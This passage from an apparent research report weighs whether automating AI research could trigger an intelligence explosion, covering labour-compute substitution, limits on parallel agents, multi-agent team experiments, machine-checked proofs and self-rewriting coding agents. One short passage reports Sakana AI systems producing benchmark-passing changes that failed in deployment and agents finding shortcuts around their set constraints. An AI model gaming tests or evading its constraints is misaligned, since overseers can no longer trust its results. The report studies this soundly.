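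Step 3 may well be wrong in its details, but METR's figures are some evidence that computing power isn't a very tight bottleneck. If AI labour raised the rate to 2.5 or 3 times the old one, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power would have to be higher than 0.5, because at 0.5 extra labour could at most double the rate.

Compounding, the last step, has the least support in the data. METR measured one change of pace and fitted a straight line to the scores after it. Compounding should make that line curve upwards, but about a year of scores on a noisy index is too little to show whether it does. Cotra's fourth step also weakens the case for the fifth, because if labour gains have to grow from between 4 and 9 to about 10 just to hold the pace steady, they have to grow even faster to raise it.

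With the equal weights in step 3, acceleration on fixed hardware requires an r above 2, and Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency was about 1.07. More hardware or experiments that need less compute would relax that condition. So compounding is possible, but it doesn't follow from a doubling. The estimate that put the loop's actual strength at 9%, below a 15% threshold, is mild evidence against it.

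*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which supports Cotra's view. This finding is probably the best evidence for the extrapolation, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

### What AI researchers expect

Researchers disagreed about an intelligence explosion before any of these measurements existed. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, most of them from frontier AI companies and universities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which models first become very good at coding, then take over parts of research, and finally run whole research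 projects. The interviewees disagreed about what would happen after that and how soon. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the frontier companies.

That divide is hard to interpret. People inside the companies see evidence that others don't, and METR's redactions show how much of it there is. But they may also have chosen to work on the technology because they already expected a great deal from it. An academic might reasonably give less weight to a forecast that nobody outside the companies can check.

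We can't infer from this sample what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part. They found some participants by searching for papers on self-improvement and intelligence explosions, and others through personal contacts and recommendations, so people with strong views on the subject were more likely to be included. The interviews are better evidence of why people hold certain views than of how common those views are. For example, seventeen participants expected companies and governments to keep more of their most capable systems for internal use. Ten said that computing power spent on serving customers is lost to research, and twelve said that releasing a model capable of research would help competitors.

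Opinion has probably moved since then. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with the modelling, had expected AI to multiply the pace of progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that range, though its figure for all developers together, 1.4, is only just above it.

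## What is gained by running many copies at once

Having ten times as many researchers speeds up research less than having the same researchers think ten times as fast. The difference matters because AI makes it easy to add researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI can do expert-level research and costs roughly as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading developers now employ thousands of people, so their research workforce could grow about a thousandfold.

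How much that growth speeds up research depends on λ, the parallel-labour exponent. In Jones's equation, the pace of research is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ. A thousand times as many researchers therefore make research about 32 times as fast if λ is 0.5, and about 8 times as fast if it is 0.3. λ is below 1 because people duplicate one another's work, spend time coordinating, and have to wait for earlier steps to finish.

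Duplication is a special problem for research. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a factory with twice the inputs can make twice as many goods, but a second copy of a discovery is nearly worthless. If 100 researchers each choose at random among 100 equally promising ideas, they will try only about 63 different ones.

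A manager could give each researcher a different idea, but coordination gets harder as a team grows. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a thousand people form almost 500,000. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) extends this pattern, known as Brooks's law, to teams of people and AI. Splitting a large team into groups cuts the number of conversations, but each group knows less about what the others have found.

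### Steps that have to wait

Even perfectly coordinated workers can't start a step that depends on an unfinished one. Amdahl's law, a rule from 1960s computer engineering, gives the resulting limit:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/N)

If 90% of a job can be divided among workers, a thousand workers finish it about ten times faster than one, because the other 10% takes just as long however many workers there are. Ten workers are already 5.3 times faster than one and a hundred are 9.2 times faster, so the last 900 add very little.

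Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the formula to science as a whole. If AI could speed up only half the work, even infinitely powerful AI would at most double the pace. Duraisamy calls this analysis simplistic, and researchers would presumably reorganise their work to avoid the slow steps. But some steps have no known shortcut. Training runs are serial, and *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives examples of inherently serial problems, such as simulating some physical systems, in which each state depends on the one before.

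Extra workers can instead take on a bigger problem, which is the idea behind Gustafson's law. In the time one worker needs for the original task, a thousand could finish one about 900 times as large. An AI company with enough chips could test a thousand ideas in the week it takes to test one. But it would have to choose all thousand before seeing any results, and the thousandth is probably much less promising than the first.

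Amdahl's law also shows why λ may not be constant. For the task that is 90% divisible, going from one worker to ten corresponds to a λ of 0.72, from ten to a hundred 0.24, and from a hundred to a thousand only 0.03. An estimate of λ from small teams would badly overstate what large ones can do.

Trammell makes the same point about research in general. If λ were constant, enough researchers could produce any pace of progress. Yet no number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements. Better tools can raise this limit on the pace of progress. An accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates agents lets an AI company use more of them on one project.

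An r above 1 is then necessary but not sufficient for a software intelligence explosion. If the tools for parallel work improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, an r above 1 is enough. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably cause an explosion, but notes that hardly anyone has studied how quickly these tools improve.

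### More copies, faster copies or more capable ones

A developer can use a gain in efficiency to run more copies of a model, run each copy faster, or run a more capable model. Speed avoids most of the losses that λ measures, since one researcher who thinks 30 times as fast doesn't have to consult extra colleagues or risk duplicating their work. Forethought's model gives thinking and experiments equal weight and sets λ at 0.6, so 30 times the speed gives a gain of 30^0.5, or about 5.5 times, while 30 times the copies gives 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or about 2.8 times. The eightfold gain from a thousand times as many researchers therefore applies to a company that can't run more experiments.

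Redwood Research similarly calculates that algorithmic progress would be about 2.15 times as fast if everyone at an AI company worked four times as fast. With λ at 0.6, four times as many staff would make it only about 1.6 times as fast.

But speed is harder to buy than copies. A language model writes one token at a time, each depending on those before it, so twice as many chips can run twice as many copies but can't run one copy twice as fast. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that the first AI to automate research fully would work at 50 times human speed. Only a factor of 5 comes from faster thinking as such. Working around the clock supplies a factor of 3, better coordination 2, and techniques such as switching to a cheaper, faster model another 2. (The product is 60, which the post rounds down.)

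The post also includes a guess at how a developer might divide later gains. Each tenfold increase in effective compute would bring 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and a 20-fold better rank among human professionals. Moving from the 1,000th-best engineer in the world to the 100th-best is a tenfold improvement in rank. For an AI that already matches the best engineer, a tenfold improvement means matching the best from ten Earths. At these rates, a millionfold increase would turn 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed into 20 million at 200 times, all far more capable than any person. Redwood Research, which calls the post speculative, expects developers to run some extra copies because some work benefits more from numbers than from intelligence. Developers would also want smaller models, which take less time to train.

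Greater capability probably helps more than extra copies or speed. Forethought estimates that doubling training efficiency is as useful as quadrupling the number of copies. By that estimate, a tenfold gain in efficiency is as useful as 100 times as many copies, which would make research 4 times as fast. If the gain is divided as Redwood Research divides it, extra copies and speed account for a factor of only about 1.6, leaving about 2.6 for capability. This calculation combines two sets of guesses, but it shows how much such forecasts rely on better researchers and not just more of them. Surveyed AI researchers expected a sixfold gain if everyone were as good as the best. On Forethought's median values, a company would need about 400 times as many ordinary researchers to match that.

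### Whether many students can replace one expert

Tadepalli doubts that any number of researchers can make up for a lack of ability. Under Jones's equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible, so he models capability and efficiency separately.

The best argument for running many copies of an AI system is that only one of them needs to find a good idea, as long as somebody can recognise it. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 copies succeeds is 63%. With 3,000 copies it is 95%. Adding copies doesn't help if the problem is beyond all of them.

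Finding the right answer among many attempts requires an easy and reliable way to check them. Suppose a test accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. If only one of 1,000 attempts is right, the test will also accept about ten wrong answers, and an expert will still have to pick out the right one. If the test accepts only one wrong answer in 100,000, almost everything it accepts will be right. Computer-checked proofs can meet that standard, and so can some measurements of how fast a program runs.

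How early a mistake shows up also matters. Suppose a discovery takes five steps, and a student gets each step right one time in ten. If the student can check only the final result, one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. If the student can check each step before going on, the discovery takes an average of ten tries per step, or 50 in total.

On tasks with automatic scores, weaker models can beat a stronger one. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), teams of ten agents running a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, overtook agents running the frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol at equal cost. But picking the best of many independent attempts soon stopped helping much, since 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the gain that about 100 did. Statistics predicts a similar pattern if scores follow a bell curve. The best of 20 attempts is then on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean,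 the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of a million is only 4.9 above.

Much AI research takes a lot of compute to test. If training methods have to be tested at full size, a thousand candidates need a thousand full-size training runs. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents did better than one on three of four tasks. The exception was training a small language model, the task closest to AI research, though one task with four agents is weak evidence. The choice of a research direction is even harder to check, because its value may not be clear for years.

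*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that current models rarely produce great insights, but that a brilliant researcher could have many automated juniors test variations on one. This could make the researcher far more productive, but the number of good insights would still limit progress. The essay suggests that with ten times as many researchers, efficiency gains might be ten times as large (which it calls unlikely), twice as large, or only 1.2 times as large. These correspond to a λ of 1, 0.3 and 0.08.

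### What copies gain and lose by being alike

Copies of one model can work together in ways that people can't. A human researcher needs years of education, but a new copy starts with everything the model has learned and can also have the notes of the copy it branched from. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. AI researchers also presumably won't leave to found a rival company.

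Copies can also try different things and combine what works. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent controlled a robot and started from the same training code. The agents tested different changes and, without human help, merged one another's successes using Git, a standard tool for combining versions of code. Adding more agents and robots greatly shortened the search for a method that worked. Forethought suggests that copies might eventually exchange their activations, the numbers a model computes as it works, instead of words. It guesses that better coordination could be worth a factor of 3 to 10.

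But copies also tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. If half of the 100 researchers in the earlier example had the same favourite idea, the group would try only about 40 different ideas instead of 63. An operator can prevent this duplication by assigning the ideas, but no copy will try the best idea if they all overlooked it when drawing up the list. A thousand copies give a thousand independent chances to solve a problem only if they fail for different reasons.

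Even a small correlation between copies' errors makes a large group of them much less useful. Suppose copies estimate how well an experiment will work, and their errors have a correlation of 0.1. The average of a thousand estimates is only about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about as accurate as the average of two.

Trammell calls the sameness of today's copies a severe limitation, suggesting that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But Trammell expects fine-tuning and continual learning to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. Developers would then have to give up some of the benefits of identical copies, since researchers who have learned different things need to explain more to one another.

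### Whether estimates from human science carry over

Economists' estimates of λ for human research vary widely. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined earlier studies and found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Most of the estimates collected in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) are between 0.1 and 0.5, though one study's range extends to 0.85.

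Forecasts about AI often use higher values. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, while Forethought uses 0.6 and says it knows of no good evidence. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation and the economy, uses 0.4 for software in one calculation and 0.14 in another. The choice greatly affects how much a thousandfold increase in researchers would achieve.

| Source | λ | Pace with 1,000 times the researchers |
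|---|---|---|
| Sequeira and Neves (average) | 0.2 | 4 times |
| *GATE* | 0.14 or 0.4 | 2.6 or 16 times |
| Forethought | 0.6 | 63 times |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.75 | 178 times |

One reason for the disagreement is that duplicated work and harder ideas can both explain why more researchers haven't produced faster progress. The two are almost impossible to separate in the US productivity data, from which Erdil and colleagues estimated a λ of 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82.

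Even a precise estimate of λ for human researchers wouldn't apply directly to copies of a model. Erdil and colleagues note that when research spending rises, some of the money may go into higher wages, and new researchers may be less productive than existing ones. Both effects make λ look lower, and neither applies to copies. Sequeira and Neves found higher values in studies that measured research by labour. An exponent of 0.2 implies that a company could dismiss nine in ten of its researchers and keep 63% of its pace, but Chan and colleagues think that AI progress would slow dramatically.

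Other differences could make λ lower for copies than for people. Human laboratories have usually gained equipment along with staff, whereas an AI workforce might grow much faster than its capacity to run experiments. Copies also think more alike than people do. The human evidence also covers much smaller increases in research effort. In the US, research effort grew by about 5% a year from 1948 to 2014, or a little under 30-fold in total. This evidence is a good reason to expect λ to be below 1, but it can't establish the value for a thousand or a million copies.

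Trammell proposes measuring the gain from adding agents directly, by giving larger and larger groups the same problem for the same length of time. Every group would start from the same point, so the effect of duplicated work wouldn't be confused with that of ideas getting harder to find. *Agensh* (2026) reports a similar experiment, although its agents were rebuilding existing software, not doing research. On one program, 8 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 90-minute check, and 128 agents had done so by the 30-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were roughly three times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4, though the checks were too far apart for a precise figure. After six hours, 128 agents had passed 51% of the tests and 1,024 agents had passed 55%. Either the larger group had reached a limit on parallel work, or the remaining tests were much harder.

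*AIRA_2* (2026) fits the performance of AI research agents with a formula in which the benefit of extra agents grows with the logarithm of their number. Under this formula, λ keeps falling as the group gets larger. But the paper required diminishing returns before fitting the data, so the fit is only weak evidence that λ falls.

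## When a team of agents beats one agent in experiments

Experiments don't show that teams of AI agents generally do better than single agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared the two on six kinds of task and found that teams scored 0.3% lower on average. But one type of team scored 81% higher than a single agent at financial analysis, and another scored 70% lower at crafting objects in Minecraft. Whether a team helps seems to depend mainly on whether the task divides into separate parts and whether something catches the agents' mistakes.

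### Four ways to organise a team

In the simplest design, several agents each attempt the whole task separately, and a vote or a test picks one answer. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 68% of the time. But if each agent is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single agent.

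In a lead-and-helpers team, one agent splits up the task, hands out the parts and combines the results. In a debate, equal agents each propose an answer, read one another's proposals and revise their own over several rounds. In a population-based design, a program produces many variants of a solution, scores them and builds new variants from the ones it keeps.

Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate among agents did not reliably beat asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Current models seem to work better under a hierarchy. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when they can use one another as tools, with a clear request and result, but struggle when the other agents are long-lived peers with their own goals and nobody is in charge.

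### One question through a lead-and-helpers team

In 2025, Anthropic built a team of agents, with a lead and helpers, into its Claude assistant to answer questions that need a lot of searching. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* gives the example of a request to list every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms.

The lead agent first makes a plan and saves it to memory, because the system cuts off anything beyond the 200,000 tokens that fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. It then splits the search into tasks and gives each helper an objective, an answer format, advice on which tools to use and limits on what to cover. The helpers search the web at the same time, each with its own context window, and send back only what they found. The lead combines their findings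 and decides whether to send out more helpers. When it has enough, another agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources. A single agent failed at the same request because it had to run its searches slowly, one after another.

Anthropic put much of its work into teaching the lead agent to delegate. Early versions launched 50 helpers for simple questions. When a lead gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one helper investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now puts rules in the lead's prompt, such as using one agent for a simple fact and more than ten for complex research. The lead also has to wait for every helper in a batch, so the slowest one can delay the whole team, which is consistent with Amdahl's law.

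On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as helpers did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. But the team probably cost much more to run. In Anthropic's usage data, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic says that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". In its analysis of another test, in which agents look for obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in scores.

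So the 90% figure isn't evidence that four agents think better than one agent with the same token budget, but it does reflect a real advantage. A single agent can't always make good use of four times as many tokens, because its context window fills up. A team lets the operator use more tokens on one question, which is worthwhile if the answer is valuable enough.

### What happens when the budgets are closer

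Kim and colleagues tried to separate the effect of how agents are organised from the effect of how much computation they use. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, alone and in four kinds of team with up to four agents, using the same tools and prompts. Each arrangement had the same limit on total reasoning rounds, so a single agent could take more rounds than each member of a team. They left one model, which Anthropic had withdrawn, out of two of the tasks, so the study covered 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement.

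The table gives the average success rate of a single agent and the change in that rate when a team does the work. The changes are relative, so −70% in the last row means that success fell from 57% to 17%.

| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Lead with helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
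| Fixing bugs in software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Agents that debated each other did 9% better than a single agent at finding information, 6% better at office tasks, and 75% better at financial analysis, where they did almost as well as a lead agent with helpers. But they did 42% worse than a single agent at crafting.

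The records of individual runs suggest why the results for financial analysis and crafting differed so much. To assess a merger, one agent can read the news and regulatory announcements, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can study the effect on operations, all without waiting for each other's results. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall, which takes three turns. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to do the crafting. The first two jobs didn't need separate agents, because looking up the recipe is instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Messages about those jobs used up rounds that the team needed for the task.

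Teams also have a more general disadvantage, even when the jobs make sense. A single agent has everything it has read and done in one context window, but agents in a team have to compress that into messages, which lose some of the detail. This matters a great deal when every step depends on exactly what happened before, and little if each part of the work stands alone.

However, the comparison was not perfectly equal. Kim and colleagues matched the number of rounds, but they estimate that teams need 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. If the teams in the table did use more tokens, part of their gain in financial analysis came from the extra tokens, and their losses on other tasks look even worse.

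For the teams in the independent agents column, the program joined the agents' answers together without comparing them or taking a vote. This isolates the effect of working in parallel, but it's a poor guide to independent attempts in general, since the usual reason for making several attempts is to pick the best one.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If this is right, tasks will stop needing teams as models improve, and teams will be useful mainly for tasks at the edge of what models can do. But six tasks are too few to establish a threshold. A single agent scores above 45% on crafting, but crafting steps also have to happen in order, so either could explain why teams failed. Two other results don't fit the threshold, since debate helped a little on office tasks, where a single agent scores well above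 45%, and a lead agent with helpers did much worse on command-line tasks, where a single agent scores below it.

Their statistical model for predicting how well an arrangement will do explains about 37% of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to, compared with 36% for a version with no measures of coordination. The full model picks the best arrangement in 87% of the held-out cases, but those cases involve the same six tasks. This is decent evidence that the best arrangement for a task stays the same from one AI model to the next, but much weaker evidence about which arrangement would work best on a new task.

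The models in this comparison date from 2025, and none of the teams had more than four agents. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with newer models and teams of up to 33 agents. The agents shared notes and files in a common folder and had no assigned roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, a communicating team solved as many tasks as a group four times its size whose agents worked separately, and the advantage grew with team size. Still, the largest team solved only about 8% of the tasks.

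Park and colleagues also tested groups of four agents on two optimisation problems. One was to pack irregular shapes tightly. The communicating team scored 0.922, while the best of four separate agents scored 0.893 and the previous record was 0.894. The other was to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with high accuracy. The team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best separate agent and 2,461 for the best human solution.

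These teams of equals did well despite the trouble one would expect from Anthropic's experience, probably because the agents shared a goal and could see from the score whether an idea worked. When one made a breakthrough, the others could build on it immediately. Park and colleagues warn that agents working separately may do better when computing power is short or when progress has no clear measure. Choosing a direction for AI research has no such measure, so it may well be one of the cases where communication helps least.

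Larger teams eventually get less efficient, but when this happens depends on how they are organised. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured teams building applications and found that tokens used per agent were lowest at about eight agents and rose in larger teams. The mathematical projects of 2026 used far more agents.

### Whether anything catches the errors

Mistakes add up in a team when one agent builds on another's work. Suppose five agents each do one step of a job and get it right 95% of the time. If nobody checks their work, the whole job is right 77% of the time. If a checker corrects four out of five mistakes after each step, each step is right 99% of the time and the whole job is right 95% of the time.

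Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams whose lead checked the helpers' work. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the number of tokens in the records, not the increase in wrong answers. Averaged over all the tasks, independent agents succeeded 37% of the time and single agents 47%, so the independent agents failed only about 1.2 times as often. After Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, error amplification had no statistically significant effect on success.

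Their results are therefore weak evidence about how much checking matters. Better evidence comes from work in which a computer does the checking and misses almost no errors.

### Two very long proofs

Some of the largest agent projects of 2026 translated known mathematics into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One project translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1995, and mathematicians expected the translation to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that dozens of Claude agents completed it in 11 days, starting on 7 August. The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of code. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, supervised them and occasionally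 told them which part to do next.

Anthropic didn't give the job to a single agent for comparison, but one agent writing 100 tokens a second without a break would take almost two years to write the roughly 6 billion tokens that the team wrote.

Anthropic's first teams of agents made some progress, but then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform built by Peng and collaborators at Columbia University. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory involved, the platform links all the mathematical statements in a project by their proofs. An agent that can't prove a statement directly can split it into smaller statements that together imply it, and other agents then look up which of these are ready to work on. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search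 for results to reuse. This before-and-after comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that the first teams needed a shared record.

Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, took on an even longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents translated it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work turned up 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed repair, as well as many small slips.

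People did more of the organising here than in the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors. The team gave the agents a blueprint that set out the proof in advance, and the finished project has 100 milestones. The most serious problem was in the published argument for one major step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and the team had to find another route. Because people and agents produced the result together, it doesn't show how far the agents would have got with only a general instruction.

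### Why machine-checked proof suits teams

A proof in Lean is unusually easy to divide among agents. To use a theorem, an agent needs only its exact statement, not its proof or the reasoning behind it. Hundreds of agents can therefore work on different theorems with very little communication, and they lose almost no information when they pass work to each other.

Lean also keeps mistakes from adding up. If an agent writes a faulty proof, Lean rejects it, so no other agent builds on it. Without this check, even a 1 in 1,000 chance of an undetected error in each proof would leave about 30 errors across the 29,500 theorems.

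Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intend. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used another program to confirm that the final statement matched the one in Lean's main library. Lean also can't check whether the lead agent has divided the problem sensibly. A bad division won't produce a false theorem, but it can waste weeks of work.

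A proof can also be correct and still be a poor piece of mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) broadly support using AI to translate mathematics on a large scale, but they worry that doing it as quickly as possible would cause lasting damage. Kevin Buzzard, who had led a human effort to translate the Fermat proof, had earlier called Anthropic's result "extraordinary" and robust enough to build on. The two positions are compatible because teams are very good at producing work that passes a checker, but someone still has to decide what the checker should require.

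*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, produced a second Fermat proof without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. The agents used an ordinary database to claim tasks and share notes. Each agent needed its own virtual machine, because when 100 agents had shared one machine, more than half of the runs had run out of memory or other resources and had to stop or restart. The team finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many tokens as the first effort. Its proof was one-seventh as long, which showed that much of the first proof was unnecessary.

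That is about nine times as fast as the original 11 days, but the larger team explains only part of the speedup. The job used a third of the tokens, and the agents wrote about three times as many tokens per hour. Having more agents can explain the higher output per hour, but not why the job needed fewer tokens. The agents ran on a newer model, and they started with a one-sentence sketch of the proof, a list of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 results that the first project had already proved. To isolate the effect of team size, an experiment would give the same model and starting material to 10, 100 and 1,000 agents.

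Both theorems already had proofs, so the agents knew that the theorems could be proved and roughly how. Agents doing AI research usually wouldn't know in advance that a solution exists or how to reach it, and few results in AI research are as easy to check as a proof.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The population design has succeeded most clearly in a small version of self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which the Japanese company Sakana AI developed with the University of British Columbia in 2025, improves the software around a model without changing the model's weights. It keeps an archive of coding agents. At each step it picks one, has it rewrite its own code, tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. The best resulting agent more than doubled the original's score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from public software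 projects, with a gain of 30 percentage points.

The developers also ran a version with no archive, in which every new agent descended from the one before it. The branching version, which kept an archive, did significantly better. One reason is that a bad change in a single line of descent handicaps every later agent, whereas an archive lets the program go back to an earlier one. An archive can also preserve changes that help only after further changes. Suppose a new editing tool lowers an agent's score from 30% to 28% because the agent uses it clumsily, but a later change to the instructions would raise the score to 40%. A program that kept only the highest-scoring agent would discard the tool and never find the improvement.

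This advantage comes from searching in several directions rather than from cooperation, since the agents in the archive don't talk to one another or divide up work. They all use the same model under the same operator, so this report counts them as a single system. The result suggests that a lone developer would benefit from keeping several lines of development going, but not that it needs independent rivals or partners.

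The gain may also be partly specific to the benchmark, since the program used programming scores to decide which agents to build on. Sakana AI reports that its self-improving systems have produced modifications that passed benchmarks but then failed in deployment, and agents that found shortcuts around the constraints it had set.

A later Sakana system, ShinkaEvolve, applies the population design to other programs. It solved complex optimisation problems with only 150 attempts. It also found a new way to balance the workload in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few specialised parts of the network. This second result is closer to AI improving itself, because it improves how developers train models and not just the software around them.

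It is less clear whether any of this counts as self-reinforcing improvement. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent from its "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes to it. An agent can get better at programming while its improver stays as people designed it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents rewrite themselves, so an agent that programs better might also be better at the rewriting, but the rules for choosing which agent to work on next stay fixed.

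A high score is also a poor predictor of how well an agent's descendants will perform. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, a successor from late 2025, therefore rates each agent by its descendants' performance. A more direct test of the feedback would have an early agent and a late agent each try to improve the same third agent, with the same budget. If the late agent improved it no more than the early one did, the system would be getting better at programming without getting better at self-improvement.

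### Several voices in one model

All these comparisons assume that a single agent is a clear baseline. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) questions this, citing a study by a team that included two of its authors. In that study, the written reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, often resembled a conversation among people with different points of view, who questioned and checked one another's claims and then settled their differences. Nobody had trained the models to do this, and it became more common when reinforcement learning rewarded them only for correct answers.

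To test whether the conversations mattered, the researchers prompted and amplified them. Evans and colleagues conclude that conversation causes the models' advantage on hard problems, and they see this as support for the view that an intelligence explosion would involve many minds rather than one.

The intervention is good evidence that a conversational style helps, but weaker evidence that the voices reflect separate perspectives. A remark such as "wait, that can't be right" may help simply because it makes the model check its last step.

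If the finding holds more widely, it could explain why debate among several copies of a reasoning model often adds so little, since each copy has already simulated a debate in its own reasoning. It also means that the number of voices doesn't show whether there is one system or many, because a model that simulates five critics still has one set of weights, one operator and one context window.

Separate agents have some advantages over voices simulated by a single model. They can work at the same time, whereas a single model writes its voices one token after another. Together, they can read more than fits in one context window. And if they run on different models, one agent may have information the others lack, or catch a mistake that copies of one model would all miss.

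## Whether trade and shared ideas let many systems outrun one

A developer that works alone has to find every improvement itself, whereas developers that trade or publish can use one another's. Suppose one developer does 30% of the world's AI research in isolation, and the others do 70% and share everything they find with one another. If progress is proportional to research, the group that shares advances 2.3 times as fast. If progress grows only with the square root of research (λ = 0.5), the group is still about 1.5 times as fast. But if the lone developer can read the others' results while hiding its own, it can use all the world's ideas, while the others can use only 70%.

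In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether one AI system would leave the rest behind. Yudkowsky expected that it would, while Hanson expected a whole economy of AI systems and people to advance together. Their posts fill much of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" means a sudden burst of self-improvement.

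### Hanson's case for many small insights

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to build better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could speed up the design of better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" that build up among a large community of makers and users.

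One team's failure is weak evidence, especially since Engelbart's tools left the thinking to people. Hanson argued more generally that the best competitor's lead is large when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when information leaks, competitors share standards, or they buy inputs from one another. He thought this explained why farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier breakthroughs, such as the form of life that displaced all others on Earth. AI projects in 2008 used many incompatible designs, but most new technologies start that way and then settle on a common design, after which improvements spread more easily.

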